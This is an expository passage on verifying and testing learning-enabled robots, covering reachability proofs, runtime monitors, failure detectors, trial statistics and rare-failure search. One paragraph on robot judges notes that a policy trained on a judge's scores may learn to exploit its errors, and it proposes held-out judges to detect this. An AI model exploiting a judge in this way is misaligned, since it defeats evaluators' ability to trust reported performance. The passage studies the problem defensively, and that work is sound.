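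The usual method for closed loops is reachability analysis. It begins with a set of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in one time step later. It then repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe, according to the model, for the period analysed.

Each computed set is usually a little too large, and the excess can build up quickly. Suppose a robot hand starts between 1 and 2 metres from a cup and halves the distance at every step. After ten steps it is between 1 and 2 millimetres away. A verifier that treats the distance x and the movement 0.5x as unrelated ranges computes a new distance between 0 and 1.5 metres after the first step. Its range grows by half at each step and is 58 metres wide after ten. Better tools account for both quantities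 depending on the same x, as linear bounds do within a network.

Because of this excess, engineers can conclude little about a robot from a failure to prove it safe. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, note that "PROVEN" is reliable, while "UNKNOWN" can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the computed sets were too large. They approximated curved functions with a different standard family of polynomials from the one most such tools use. On one test function, the usual approximation gave a range about 30 million times the true width, while the replacement gave one 1.3 times the true width. Some results changed from UNKNOWN to PROVEN with the controllers and their models unchanged.

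Current tools handle only a few state variables. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools, including their own CLIPPER, on 12 tasks from the previous year's closed-loop competition. CLIPPER certified six of the eight tasks whose specifications hold. The largest of those six, a cruise controller and an attitude controller, have six state variables each. CLIPPER also computed the reachable states of an airplane with 12 variables, but could not certify it because its specification does not hold. No tool solved a drone task that also has 12 variables. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, and more if the model includes objects or people. The comparison used motion in discrete time steps, and the three researchers caution that a tool's performance in continuous time does not automatically carry over to discrete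 time.

The proofs also start from small sets of possible states. In one task, a simple car must reach a goal within ten seconds. In the version that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the car starts inside a square 0.05 units wide, with a heading known to within 0.01 radians. Covering a square 10 units wide and every heading would take about 25 million such sets. At 13 seconds each, the fastest time in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, this would take one computer more than ten years and would cover only a narrow band of speeds. An engineer could use many computers or better methods, but each added state variable multiplies the work.

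Even a successful proof covers only a model of the robot. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to a formula for computing the next state, and that extending them to continuous motion requires an additional error bound. Friction, worn gears and delayed sensor readings can add further errors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of a robot arm for capturing space debris, in which researchers combined formal verification with simulation and physical tests. Some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation exceeded what the hardware could do.

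### Lyapunov certificates

Reachability follows a robot for a fixed time, so a longer task takes more work. A Lyapunov certificate can cover unlimited time with a single check. It is a function V that, like height above the bottom of a valley, is zero at the robot's target state and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers V, the robot will settle at the target. For the hand that halves its distance x to the cup, V = x² works because each step reduces V from x² to x²/4.

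When a neural network controls the robot, engineers often train a second network to serve as V. The verifier then has to prove that

V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in a region. Li and colleagues point out two complications. At the target itself both sides equal zero, so the strict inequality fails there and the proof needs a small tolerance. The robot must also stay within the region where the inequality holds. Engineers therefore choose a limit ρ, so that all states with V below ρ lie inside the region. Since V keeps falling, a robot that starts below ρ will remain there.

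The competition tasks for a simplified drone, which moves only in a vertical plane, use this method. The drone's state has six variables, and each task covers a ring of states in which V lies between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved the property for 68 rings and found violations in the other 12. To make the problem easier for the tools, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them. The proof therefore shows that the controller would stabilise this approximation of the drone, but the result may not hold for a real one.

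Engineers can close this gap if they know how large the model's errors can be. If V falls by at least 0.1 at each step in the model, and the model's errors can change that result by at most 0.05, then V falls by at least 0.05 at each step on the real drone. But the 0.05 error limit comes from flight measurements, so the guarantee depends partly on experiments. Related functions, called barrier functions, define a set of states that the robot must not leave, and engineers can also enforce this limit while the robot operates.

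### Requirements that depend on what a camera sees

The most serious objection to relying on proofs is that many important requirements can't be stated mathematically. The National Academies report raised this problem for images of cars, and it applies equally to people. To prove that a tea robot will never hit a person, a verifier would need a definition of the set of all images that show a person within reach. Nobody can define that set in terms of pixels, so a faster verifier would not help.

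One response is to prove only that the network gives the same answer when a known image changes slightly. In the indoor-object benchmark, the image changes because the camera moves, which is more relevant to a robot than altering arbitrary pixels. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 such proofs, each starting from an image that somebody had already labelled. These proofs can show that a network is fragile, but they do not provide a definition of what counts as a person.

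A more ambitious proof concerns the taxiing controller, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers replaced the camera with a generative model, a network that produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. They joined this network to the controller, which left four inputs instead of thousands and lets engineers state requirements in terms of position and heading. Nine tools resolved all 60 tasks, which involved checking whether the steering stays close to a simpler formula.

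The proof covers only images that the generative model can produce. If a baggage cart never appeared in its training data, the model may be unable to generate one, so the proof may not apply when a real cart blocks the taxiway. Engineers can test whether the generated images resemble real ones, but a finite test cannot show that the model covers everything the camera will record. A related benchmark uses generated images of a vehicle at a chosen distance to test whether another network estimates that distance correctly. α,β-CROWN resolved 20 of the benchmark's tasks and found violations in 12 of them, so the method can at least find faults.

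*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests stating requirements in terms of the scene rather than pixels, because collision rules concern objects and distances. The perception software would produce an explicit description of the scene, including how uncertain that description is. A written contract would set out what the description should guarantee and under what conditions. Engineers could then verify the rest of the robot on the assumption that perception meets the contract.

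For the tea robot, the contract might be that perception reports the distance to any person to within 20 centimetres. Suppose the arm moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second, checks the distance ten times a second and needs 5 centimetres to stop. It begins to brake as soon as the reported distance falls below 35 centimetres. At the previous reading, the reported distance was at least 35 centimetres, so the person was at least 15 centimetres away. The arm can travel 5 centimetres between readings and another 5 while braking, which leaves at least 5 centimetres to spare if the person keeps still. An engineer can prove this without referring to pixels, and can extend the proof to a moving person by assuming a maximum speed.

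The contract is now the difficult part, because a proof about braking cannot protect a person whom the perception system misses. Evidence that such misses are rare has to come from testing, so claims about the whole robot's dependability can be no stronger than the test results. Zheng and colleagues accept that such contracts are not guarantees in themselves and may have to state probabilities. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well the approach works on a deployed robot.

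The contract also requires a boundary in the software between perception and control. The kind of hybrid design that Sifakis and Harel favour has one, but an end-to-end policy may not. Developers of such a policy could add a separate perception system and a simple controller that overrides the policy when someone is too close. Engineers could then prove properties of the override without analysing the policy's billions of parameters.

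The objection therefore rules out a complete proof that a camera-driven robot will never hit anyone, but proofs about speed, braking and distance are still possible. These can make a robot's limits predictable as long as their assumptions hold. A care worker cannot tell from watching the arm whether perception still meets those assumptions, so the robot must detect when it doesn't and respond safely.

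## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

A runtime monitor checks a robot's behavior while it works and intervenes when the robot nears a limit. Engineers can then verify only the small layer of software that supervises the learned policy, such as a distance check and a braking routine, and not the policy itself. The policy can propose any movement, but the robot carries out only those the layer allows.

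### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. A learned controller runs the robot most of the time, and a monitor checks the robot's state and each action the controller proposes. If the monitor rejects an action, a switch transfers control of the motors to a fallback controller simple enough to verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update software while a machine was running. In learning-based robots, the learned controller takes the place of the untested new controller.

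The monitor has to act before a safety violation becomes unavoidable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety constraint, from recoverable ones, from which the fallback controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If a robot is moving at full speed towards a wall ten centimetres away, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because it can no longer stop in time. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the monitor therefore rejects any action that could take the robot out of the recoverable states within one time step.

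Engineers then have to prove that the fallback controller works from every recoverable state and that the switch always happens in time. Neither proof involves the neural network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key design challenge. The monitor must switch early enough to prevent a crash, but if it switches too early, the fallback controller runs most of the time and the learned skill is wasted. The monitor in that study runs a reachability analysis while the vehicle drives and switches when the region the vehicle could reach touches an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

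Aviation has a standard practice for this design, ASTM International's F3269. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. F3269 calls the untrusted software a "complex function" and the arrangement around it "run-time assurance". The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, so developers have to build them to a high level of assurance, while the complex function can meet a lower one.

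### Stopping distance and control barrier functions

For a mobile robot, the recoverable states depend mainly on stopping distance. A robot that moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a rate a needs

vt + v²/(2a).

A robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², needs 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres to stop. At 0.5 m/s it needs about 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 metres. A monitor that checks ten times a second must allow for another 0.1 metres of travel at the higher speed, so it should switch to the fallback controller 0.55 metres from the obstacle. These distances assume the obstacle is stationary. A person walking towards the faster robot at 1.2 m/s covers 0.84 metres in the 0.7 seconds the robot takes to stop.

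A monitor that only switches lets the robot approach at full speed and then brakes hard. A control barrier function slows it gradually instead. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 in every safe state. To keep a robot 0.3 metres from a person, h can be the distance between them minus 0.3. The robot must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin h can shrink quickly while it is large, but more slowly as it gets smaller, and it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as it can always find an action that meets the condition.

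A filter enforces the condition by choosing, at each step, the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over all permitted actions u.

Suppose α(h) = h, in units of metres and seconds, and the person stands still. At a distance of 0.8 metres, h is 0.5, so the robot can approach at up to 0.5 m/s. If the policy commands an approach at 0.8 m/s, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. The filter doesn't change a command to approach at 0.3 m/s or to move sideways.

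This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so the engineer has to check that the rule leaves enough room to stop. At 1.0 m/s, the rule guarantees at least 1.0 metre before the boundary, and the robot needs only 0.45 metres to stop. If the engineer chose α(h) = 3h to make the robot faster, the rule would allow 1.0 m/s with only 0.33 metres of room, and the robot would overshoot the boundary.

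Moving people are harder to allow for. If someone 0.8 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the first rule requires the robot to back away at 0.7 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, the robot has no permitted action and the guarantee no longer holds. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) recommends such methods to regulators, but calls safe interaction with moving people a fundamental challenge because their intentions are seldom known.

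### Failure detectors and conformal prediction

Nobody has a formula for h that becomes negative when a robot is about to drop a cup, so for failures like this researchers build detectors that give each moment of a run a failure score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two warning signs. One is that the values inside the policy's network differ from those it produced on its training data. The other is that each new chunk of movement the policy plans repeatedly differs from the overlapping, unused part of the last one, which probably means the policy is in difficulty.

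Engineers then decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Many use conformal prediction, which sets this threshold from past runs. Suppose a robot completes 20 successful runs, and engineers set the threshold at the highest score from those runs. If the next successful run is like those 20, each of the 21 is equally likely to contain the highest score. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

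This argument doesn't depend on the detector's quality. A detector that produced random scores would have the same guarantee but catch only about 5% of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) state in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that their guarantee concerns how well the detector recognises successes, not failures. A guarantee about failures would require collecting failed runs, but these can damage the robot and can't cover every way of failing.

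The guarantee also weakens when there are few calibration runs. Ten runs can't support a false-alarm limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Römer's team used ten for each physical task, yet averaged results over limits from 1% to 10%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for small samples and describes its error level as approximate.

New runs must also resemble the calibration runs, and those in a new care home may not. *SAFE* (2025) calibrated a detector on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. The detector exceeded the false-alarm limit on three of the five benchmarks. *SAFECAST* (2026) investigates whether deliberately altered examples can make detectors more robust to such changes.

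Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, collected examples of failure, which let them bound the rate of missed failures as well as false alarms. Their method looks for an alarm threshold that meets a target for each rate with 90% confidence, and does not certify the detector if it finds none. This happened in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target. Engineers would then learn before deployment that the detector wasn't good enough. When the method did certify a detector, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm target held in only 40–86% of certified experiments, even though the targets were lenient, allowing false alarms in 10–50% of successful runs.

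### What detectors have caught on physical robots

*SAFE* reports tests on a Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. A randomly chosen failed run had a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one 87% of the time on familiar tasks and 64% on unfamiliar ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Römer and colleagues had one robot fold a rope into a pretzel and another push a chair. Averaged over failed and successful runs, their failure detector classified 85% of the rope runs and 96% of the chair runs correctly. Its alarms came about a third of the way through the time allowed for the rope task and about a quarter of the way through for the chair task.

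But these results used a type of threshold that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. Across those two tasks and three simulated ones, this type caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 35% of successes. A type that the guarantee does cover wrongly flagged 16% of successes, but it caught only 72% of failures and raised alarms later.

Seligmann and colleagues ran two vision-language-action models, X-VLA and π0.5, about 80 times on each of six physical tasks. The table shows five of the tasks. Each of the two warning signs had a 5% false-alarm limit, so together they should cause false alarms in at most about 10% of successful runs.

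| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks (precise placement) | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer (many stages) | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen (many stages) | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T (precise placement) | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer (depends on the instruction) | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Some of the false-alarm rates are unreliable because the robots had few successful runs. X-VLA's 17% is one false alarm in about six successful runs, and its 0% on Stack T appears to come from a single successful run. The 33% for π0.5 is more reliable because it comes from dozens of successful runs. The share of failures caught also varies too much between models and tasks for an engineer to assume that a detector will work as well on another robot.

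A detector also has to leave enough time to act. Podolinsky and colleagues counted an alarm as early if it came at or before the moment the mistake became apparent. On eight physical tasks, their detector scored 48 out of 100 for early detection on familiar tasks and 26 on unfamiliar ones. Random alarms at the start of each run would score about 20, so the detector was only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar tasks.

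An alarm raised before a failure may still leave too little time to brake. In the simulated tests, the policy chose new movements every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one step before a failure left 0.4 seconds, less than the 0.45 seconds the robot in the braking example needs to stop from 0.5 m/s.

### When the monitor can't see the problem

Neither a barrier function nor a proof about braking can protect a person whom the perception system misses. Zheng and colleagues argue that noisy sensors and unfamiliar surroundings inevitably cause errors in the scene description that a monitor relies on. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when it is outside its intended conditions, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. This helps only if the software can detect that it is outside those conditions.

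A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive skin can measure distance or contact without a neural network, which gives the monitor some independence from the policy. A detector that reads the policy's internal values is less independent, because those values may look normal even when the policy fails to detect a cable across the floor.

Choosing the right fallback can also depend on perception. Yang and colleagues describe a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misjudged the situation, and the car began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is usually a sensible response, but here it caused further injury.

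### Interventions that make a robot harder to foresee

When failures are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good detector. Suppose a tea-serving robot fails in 10 of 1,000 hand-overs, and its detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The detector will stop the robot about 59 times, nine for real failures and about 50 for false alarms. A care worker usually won't be able to identify a reason for the stop.

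Switching controllers can itself cause surprising behaviour. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) lists sudden transitions among the main problems with Simplex and proposes blending the two controllers' commands, with weights that change over time. Blending makes the movement smoother, but the blended command needs checking too. If the policy steers left around a person and the fallback controller steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight towards the person.

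In the traditional design, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is predictable, but the robot doesn't finish its task, such as bringing a resident her tea. If the robot hands control back to the policy, it may switch back and forth near the limit. A monitor can therefore make the robot's next movement harder to predict, even though it makes the robot's limits more predictable. To reduce this switching, engineers usually require some extra margin before the policy resumes.

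### Robots that cannot safely stop

For a robot arm bolted to a bench, the fallback can be to cut the power and apply the brakes. A humanoid robot's motors must constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 60-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.75 metres, the fall releases about 440 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 4.5 metres. Yang and colleagues cite one malfunction in which a Unitree H1 lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment.

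The fallback controller for such a robot has to keep it balanced while it crouches or sits down. This is much harder to verify than a braking routine, and on many humanoids the balancing software is itself a learned policy. The robot also needs working joints and power throughout the manoeuvre, so the fallback may be unavailable in the emergencies when it is needed. A reserve battery covers a power failure but not a broken knee, and no controller can prevent a fall after a hard enough push.

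Operators can keep people out of the area where the robot might fall, which is roughly a circle with a radius equal to its height. This is practical in a warehouse but not for a robot that hands people drinks. A wide, wheeled base removes most of the risk of falling because it stays upright without power, but it can't climb stairs. Standards bodies are still working out what to require of robots that have to balance to stay upright.

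### Harms that break no distance rule

A robot that gives a resident someone else's medicine may move slowly, keep its distance and hold the cup level. A barrier function based on position or speed would not detect the mistake, and a failure detector might miss it too. Seligmann and colleagues warn that theirs can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction, because the policy's plans remain consistent and its internal values resemble those seen before. They suggest adding a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is doing what it was asked to do, but that model would also be learned and would make errors of its own.

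A simpler monitor is possible for medicine. The robot could scan the barcode on the package and the resident's wristband, compare both with the prescription, and hold on to the cup if they don't match. This check works because a pharmacist has already recorded which medicine each resident should get. No such record shows whether a resident is too drowsy to swallow a tablet, so someone has to anticipate that danger and find a way to measure it before a monitor can guard against it.

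## Physical trials and the search for rare failures

Engineers run a robot many times and count its failures to find dangers nobody anticipated and to learn how often it fails. This method doesn't depend on how the robot works inside, so it suits a policy with billions of parameters as well as a short program. A few dozen runs can show that a robot usually succeeds, but showing that it almost never hurts anyone can take more runs than anyone could carry out.

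### What twenty trials can show

If a tea robot completes 16 of 20 hand-overs, its measured success rate is 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be 65% or 90%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Clopper-Pearson method sets the lower end at the rate where the robot would have only a 2.5% chance of completing 16 or more hand-overs, and the upper end at the rate where it would have only a 2.5% chance of completing 16 or fewer. This gives a 95% interval of 56% to 94%.

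Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, note that many common formulas for a confidence interval on a probability don't guarantee the stated confidence, whereas Clopper-Pearson does. They use a one-sided version to bound a robot's probability of failure. However complicated the robot is, the bound depends only on the number of runs, how many of them failed, and the chance of a wrong bound that the engineer accepts.

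More trials narrow the interval slowly. The typical error in a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of trials, so halving the error takes four times as many trials. With 40 successes in 50 trials the interval is 66–90%, and with 160 in 200 it is still 74–85%. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, calculate that 50 trials generally leave an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. Most studies use fewer, usually 20 to 40 according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. With 20 trials, two more successes raise the measured rate from 70% to 80%.

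### The rule of three and 275 million miles

A perfect score leaves room for doubt too. A robot that fails with probability p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

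p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 trials it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%. To show that a robot spills fewer than one cup in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 hand-overs without a spill. At five minutes each, including refilling the cup and resetting the robot, that is 250 hours of testing. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

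*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, made this calculation famous in 2016, before any company ran driverless taxis on a large scale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they took a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

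The test is also hard to pass. A car whose fatality rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe has only about a 75% chance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Milder harms are quicker to measure because they happen more often. The study, published by the research organisation RAND, gives American rates for 2015 of 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. Demonstrating the injury rate would take just under four million injury-free miles. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a machine can avoid minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

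### A blinded comparison of robot policies

Developers more often ask which of two policies is better. Answering this requires many trials and also safeguards against bias, because the person resetting the objects may unconsciously give a favoured policy easier arrangements. Barreiros and colleagues, at Toyota Research Institute, designed their study to prevent this. They tested whether large behaviour models, which learn from demonstrations of hundreds of tasks, do better than policies trained from scratch on a single task. They ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated trials.

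The people running the physical trials did not know which policy was in control. They set up each starting arrangement by matching the camera's view to a reference image, then tested every policy on it in random order before moving to the next. A change in lighting would therefore affect all the policies about equally. The team aimed for tasks that the robots would complete about half the time, so that differences between policies would be visible.

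After further training on each task, the large models did better than single-task policies when results were pooled over all tasks. They also learned new tasks from less data. On a physical breakfast-table task, a large model trained on 15% of the available demonstrations got further than a single-task policy trained on all of them.

Results for individual tasks were less clear, even with 200 simulated runs of each. Under familiar conditions, the further-trained model was significantly better on three of 16 tasks and worse on one, turning a cup upside down. In 89 of the 200 runs of that task, the robot never left its starting position. When the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions, the model was significantly better on ten of the 16 tasks.

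Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because many of the differences they found appeared only with unusually large samples. After the trials, they discovered an error in how their software had scaled some training data. A smaller set of simulations suggested that the error had little effect under familiar conditions, but choices about data scaling often affected performance more than the policy's design did. The accompanying dataset, *Data from* (2026), lists the outcomes of individual runs, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

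The intervals apply only to the policies the team tested. Retraining the same design from a different random start could produce a policy with a different success rate. The team did not measure this variation because it would have been very expensive.

### Stopping early and comparing many policies

Running 50 trials for every comparison wastes time when one policy is obviously better. Engineers could save trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference looks significant, but this makes false winners more likely. A standard test assumes a fixed number of trials, and each additional check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. If two policies are equally good, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level raise the risk of a false winner to about 14%.

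Sequential tests account for repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The engineer chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of error, such as 50 trials of each policy and 5%. STEP spreads the risk evenly, allowing 0.1 percentage points per trial in this example. Before testing begins, it calculates how likely two equally good policies are to reach each possible score, such as nine successes against two. It then marks as many scores as possible as decisive while keeping the accumulated risk within the allowance. The engineer stops testing when the policies reach a decisive score.

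In one physical experiment, a robot folded a towel using two versions of a policy, one from early in training and one from much later. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. STEP detected the difference after 19 trials of each. With a maximum of 500 trials instead of 50, it needed 23, so planning for a longer test added only four trials per policy. Two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials, and STEP had not detected a difference after 100 trials of each. A conventional test would need roughly 490 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

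Scores that record partial progress can further reduce the number of trials needed. A robot that picks up a carrot and drops it has done better than one that never moves, but a pass-or-fail score records both as failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores that record partial progress and reports that they require fewer trials.

Comparing many policies raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Five policies form ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives far more than a 5% chance of at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs is tested at the 0.5% level. Toyota's team corrected for the number of policies within each task but not for the number of tasks. Over 16 tasks, chance alone could produce nearly one false difference on average,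 so one of the few differences found under familiar conditions may not be real.

Picking the best performer causes a similar problem. If 20 policies each succeed 80% of the time and each gets 20 trials, there is a 76% chance that at least one will score 95% or better. Developers who chose that policy would overestimate it. Vincent and colleagues show that a performance bound needs correcting when engineers use the same runs to choose the policy. If the chosen policy had no failures in n trials, correcting for 20 candidates raises the rule of three's bound on its failure rate from about 3/n to about 6/n. Engineers can avoid the correction by testing the chosen policy again in new trials.

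### Who decides whether a run succeeded

These calculations assume a correct count of successes. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of judging robots, which it calls verifiers. Most of these only score behaviour, unlike the neural-network verifiers that search for proofs. People give the most direct judgment of whether a robot did what was wanted, but their time is expensive. A written rule, such as "the cup is within two centimetres of the saucer's centre", is easy to apply but can miss spilled tea. Trained models can score videos of almost any task. The verifiers that take the least extra work use signals that the policy already computes, such as its uncertainty, but a policy can have low uncertainty even when it fails, so the failure may get a high score.

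The survey finds that the cheaper and faster a judge is to consult, the less credible it is. Researchers have established credibility least often for judges that are trained models or a policy's own signals. In one case the survey cites, leading general-purpose models counted a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. Accuracy also depends on the kind of video. One judge was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a world model, a learned simulator, than on recordings of the same tasks. Of 13 evaluation resources that Wan and colleagues audited, two lacked measurements of their judges' errors on the kind of data being judged. Both used vision-language models to score generated videos.

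Human judges make mistakes too. Toyota's team had about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical runs rechecked by other people, who disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of those runs. That matters little for a policy that succeeds half the time, but if a robot failed once in 1,000 runs, the same rate would produce about 23 disputed verdicts for every real failure. To measure rare failures, engineers need a more objective record, such as force sensor readings or a weight measurement that shows whether any tea has left the cup.

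Training can also exploit a judge's mistakes, because a policy rewarded for high scores may learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of judges not used in training. If the score rises by 40 percentage points with the original judge but by 10 with the panel, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the measured improvement. Nobody has yet published a shared benchmark of how easily policies can exploit robot judges.

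Accurately judging whether a robot completed its task may reveal little about its safety, since a robot can deliver the tea and bump the resident's arm on the way. According to the survey, benchmarks that check safety separately consistently show that policies which complete more tasks are not safer. This is evidence that capability alone will not make robots safe, but it doesn't show whether the failures of more capable robots are easier to predict.

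### Importance sampling

Serious failures are usually too rare to find by repeating ordinary tasks, and there are too many possible situations to test them all. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoids at Figure AI, recommends many random simulations and deliberately difficult environments, along with formal guarantees, for robots trained by reinforcement learning.

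Random runs alone are a slow way to measure a rare failure. The typical relative error in an estimated failure rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs, or 190 years for a single robot doing one run a minute. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% would take almost four times as many runs.

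Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests, then corrects for having done so. Each run receives a weight:

w = probability of these conditions in use / probability of these conditions in the tests.

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

For example, a tea robot might hit a resident's hand only when the resident reaches early and sunlight is dazzling the camera. If each condition occurs independently in one hand-over in 1,000, they coincide once in a million. Engineers could make each occur in half of their simulated hand-overs, so both occur in a quarter. A run with both conditions then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.25, or 0.000004. In 300 runs the robot should fail about 75 times, giving an estimate of 75 × 0.000004/300, which is one in a million. The typical error is 10%, the same as for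 100 million random runs.

The saving is this large only because the engineers already know what causes the failure. Usually they have to find that out during testing. An adaptive method starts with ordinary conditions, picks out the most dangerous runs, makes conditions like those more common, and repeats. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used such a method to test a complete self-driving system in simulated highway traffic. It needed between a half and a twentieth of the effort of random simulation, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the 300,000-fold saving in the tea example.

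Importance sampling can also give a precise but wrong answer. If sunlight dazzles the camera once in 100 hand-overs instead of the assumed once in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method can also miss other causes that nobody suspects. Suppose such causes add two failures in every million ordinary hand-overs. Only about 75 of the 300 test runs would be ordinary, so they would almost certainly include no such failure. The estimate would stay at one in a million when the true rate was three in a million, and the calculated error would not reflect the difference. Badithela and colleagues point out that engineers find it difficult to model the real mix of conditions in a simulator, and that guarantees based on the wrong mix can be biased.

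### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. In a simulation, a search program chooses the disturbances that would normally be random, such as sensor errors or a person's movements. It chooses them at each time step and receives a score at the end of the run. Unlikely disturbances lower the score, in proportion to the logarithm of their probability, and ending the run without a failure lowers it much more. The penalty for not failing is smaller if the run came close to failure, which guides the search toward failures. The program uses the scores to choose better disturbances in the next run.

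The penalty for unlikely disturbances steers the search away from very improbable failures. A tea robot might hit a hand after five large sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of one in 100, which gives the whole sequence a probability of one in ten billion. It might also hit a hand after one such error if the resident reaches early, which happens one time in 1,000. That combination has a probability of one in 100,000, so the search penalizes it less, and engineers should probably fix it first.

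Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. The search was better than random simulation at finding near collisions, and the ones it found were more likely to occur.

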